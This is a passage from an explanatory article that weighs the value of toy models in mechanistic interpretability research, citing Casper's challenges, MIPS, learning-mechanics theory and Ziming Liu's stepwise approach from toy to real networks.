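Another simplification put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position, and it worked well on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in the training data, the original model got about 75% of the closing brackets right, and the simplified model did slightly better. Relying on the four-direction version would therefore lead someone to expect failures where the original model succeeds, and relying on the single-position version would lead them to slightly overestimate its accuracy on these deeper strings.

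The researchers repeated the experiment with larger models trained on Java code. The simplified versions were again less faithful on code with deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gap tended to be larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, and smaller for those that draw on many nearby clues. This is a problem for mechanistic explanations, because researchers have had the most success explaining precise rules.

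A later test on a much larger model, Gemma 2, gave a similar result. Smith and colleagues' probe scored lower when it was given a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the model's activations, mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Friedman and colleagues could measure the illusion because they controlled the training data and knew which test strings were new. It is difficult to know which inputs are new to a language model trained on much of the internet. *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* turns the same idea into a contest in which participants predict how a toy model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Participants who have only found a pattern in familiar data should do badly.

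### Why some researchers distrust toy problems

Neel Nanda, who helped to explain the modular-addition networks, has warned against relying too much on work of this kind. He thinks people who come to AI safety through theoretical arguments are especially likely to play with toy models and form elegant hypotheses about real ones. Some write detailed research proposals that include no check of whether the same thing happens in the language models they care about. He considers this a crucial mistake, because real models are messy. Still, his own work shows that he accepts toy models as a starting point.

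Stephen Casper of MIT raised a more basic objection in a 2023 series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He argued that explaining a network mechanistically is a form of program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages. Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that does what somebody wants. Nobody would try to solve that problem by having people write and study simple algorithms for search or modular addition. Casper therefore does not expect solving toy interpretability problems by hand to lead to much progress on real ones. He also thinks toy research should eventually produce tools that can compete with other engineering methods, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of work on circuits.

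To set a harder test, Casper published two networks and challenged researchers to recover the program that had labelled each one's training data. These were still toy problems, but he designed them to be less convenient than a simple network trained on a familiar task. Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the first network was a small classifier for images of handwritten digits and the second was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories.

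A team that spent a hackathon on the challenges solved the first one. Its post about the second, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, explains how the transformer assigns its labels but does not identify Casper's program. The team argued that recovering the program from the network was infeasible because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution, with some reservations.

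Even with a toy model, knowing how the data was labeled may not tell us what the network computes. Casper knew exactly which program had produced the labels, but that program correctly described only the data, not the network. If he had graded the team's explanation only by whether it matched his program, he would have rejected an explanation that may well have been right.

The challenges don't refute Casper's main argument either. They show that skilled people can explain unfamiliar toy networks, but doing so took time and expertise even for very small ones. If the difficulty lies in relying on people, researchers could automate the work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Opening the AI black box* with MIPS, which converts a trained recurrent network into a finite-state machine and then into Python code. GPT-4 solved 30 of 62 algorithmic tasks, and MIPS solved 32, including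 13 that GPT-4 did not.

Casper could cite MIPS in support of his view, since MIPS treats interpretability as program synthesis and automates most of the process. But MIPS also came from research on toy problems, and short algorithms can solve all of its tasks, which may not be true of predicting ordinary text.

### Why others defend them

One commenter on Casper's post replied that in a huge number of cases in science, toy problems led to theories that helped with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms could be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper accepted the point about history but found the rest rather vague. He thought it far from obvious that such insights would be especially useful for safety.

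Two of the best examples in defence of toy models come from biology. Gregor Mendel worked out regularities of heredity by crossing peas, whose traits he could isolate and count. The cancer researcher Judah Folkman treated tumours in mice with drugs that stop them from growing blood vessels. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, he is said to have replied that he could probably cure you if you were a mouse. Doctors now treat people with drugs based on the same idea.

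These examples show that a small system can be worth studying before anyone knows how far the results extend. They are weaker evidence that toy transformers will be useful. Mice and people share ancestors and most of their biology, so researchers have reason to expect similar mechanisms, but many treatments that work in mice still fail in people. Toy transformers and language models share an architecture and a training method, but they often learn from completely different data. People also remember the toy models that produced useful results and forget the rest, so a list of successes does not show how often the approach works.

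Toy problems are also practical, because they take little compute and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. New methods often work badly at first. Testing them on small networks helps researchers decide which to develop, and they can later drop any that fail on larger models. Small networks are also good for teaching. In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, people reverse-engineer a small network, such as one that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten.

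Some practitioners also value toy models because it is clear what an explanation of one covers. Suppose researchers want to know how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They could study a large language model on such sentences alone, or train a toy model to do only this task. The large model may contain other circuits that overlap with the one they find but stay inactive on these sentences. On a wider range of text, those circuits could become active and make the explanation misleading. With the toy model, researchers can study everything it was trained to do. They are more likely to explain it correctly, and nobody will mistake their explanation for one of the large model.

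### What a theory of training could add

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that theorists understand only systems that are primitive compared with language models. They agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but argue that theories of its building blocks are already useful.

One of their examples is a successful transfer from small networks to large ones. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and engineers find a good value by trial and error. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so a value that works for a small network is too high for a large one. Theorists studied what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide, and worked out how to adjust the settings so that the best value stays almost constant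 across widths. Engineers can then search for it on a small network and use it to train a large one.

The small networks were a poor guide until the theory showed how to adjust for their size. Researchers have no comparable theory for circuits that would predict whether a network that adds angles with one layer will still do so with 50. Simon and colleagues hope for a general theory of how training works, which they call learning mechanics. If it succeeded, it could do for toy transformers what Newton's laws do for the model of the Earth's orbit, and let researchers work out which findings hold in larger networks.

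Proponents of learning mechanics don't expect it to explain what a network's parts mean. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and say that a theory of aggregate statistics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. The learning rate is a single number, so its transfer from small models to large ones is not much evidence that readable descriptions of algorithms will transfer too.

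Simon and colleagues also expect the theory that applies to realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. If so, some toy models are exceptions to the rules that large networks follow, rather than simple examples of them.

### Getting from the toy model to the real one in steps

Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) addresses the most common criticism of toy models, which is that what works in one may fail in a real model, or may work there for a different reason. Liu, a physicist by training who helped to discover the Pizza algorithm, thinks the problem is that researchers treat toy and real models as separate. He recommends building a series of models between them and changing one thing at a time.

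He points out that AI researchers can simplify the network, the data or both. Physicists can simplify only their models, because they cannot choose how nature behaves. On his definition, anything except a complex network trained on complex data is a toy model. The earlier cases and some neighbouring research fit into his scheme like this:

| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | One-layer transformers trained on modular addition | Language-model architectures trained on controlled tasks |
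| **Complex data** | Attention-only transformers trained on ordinary text | Large language models |

One of Liu's students noticed a strange effect in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on a standard set of small photographs. The student reproduced the effect with a tiny network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether it had the same cause. A measurement that worked on the toy model did not work on the real one. Liu suggested keeping the large network and training it on only ten images, one for each category. If the effect has the same cause there as in the toy model, the student can add more images. If it does not, the difference must come from the network or the remaining complexity of the images, which is a much narrower question than the original.

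Some research on transformers already follows this pattern. Zhong and colleagues trained networks partway between the designs that produced the Pizza and the Clock, and Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations across a range of model sizes. Studying only the extremes would have shown them that an explanation stopped working without showing where it did.

The same approach could help with the dispute over how language models add. Researchers could begin with a network that adds on a circle, then give it ordinary sums with carrying, then mix the sums with text, and finally enlarge the network. At each stage they could repeat the test of changing the angle that represents one number. The order of the steps might matter, since a network that learns text first may find a different way to add. The intermediate networks will also be harder to understand than the first one, just as the Stockholm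 model is harder to understand than Schelling's grid. But if the angle test failed at some stage, researchers would know which change had caused the failure and where to look for the new method.
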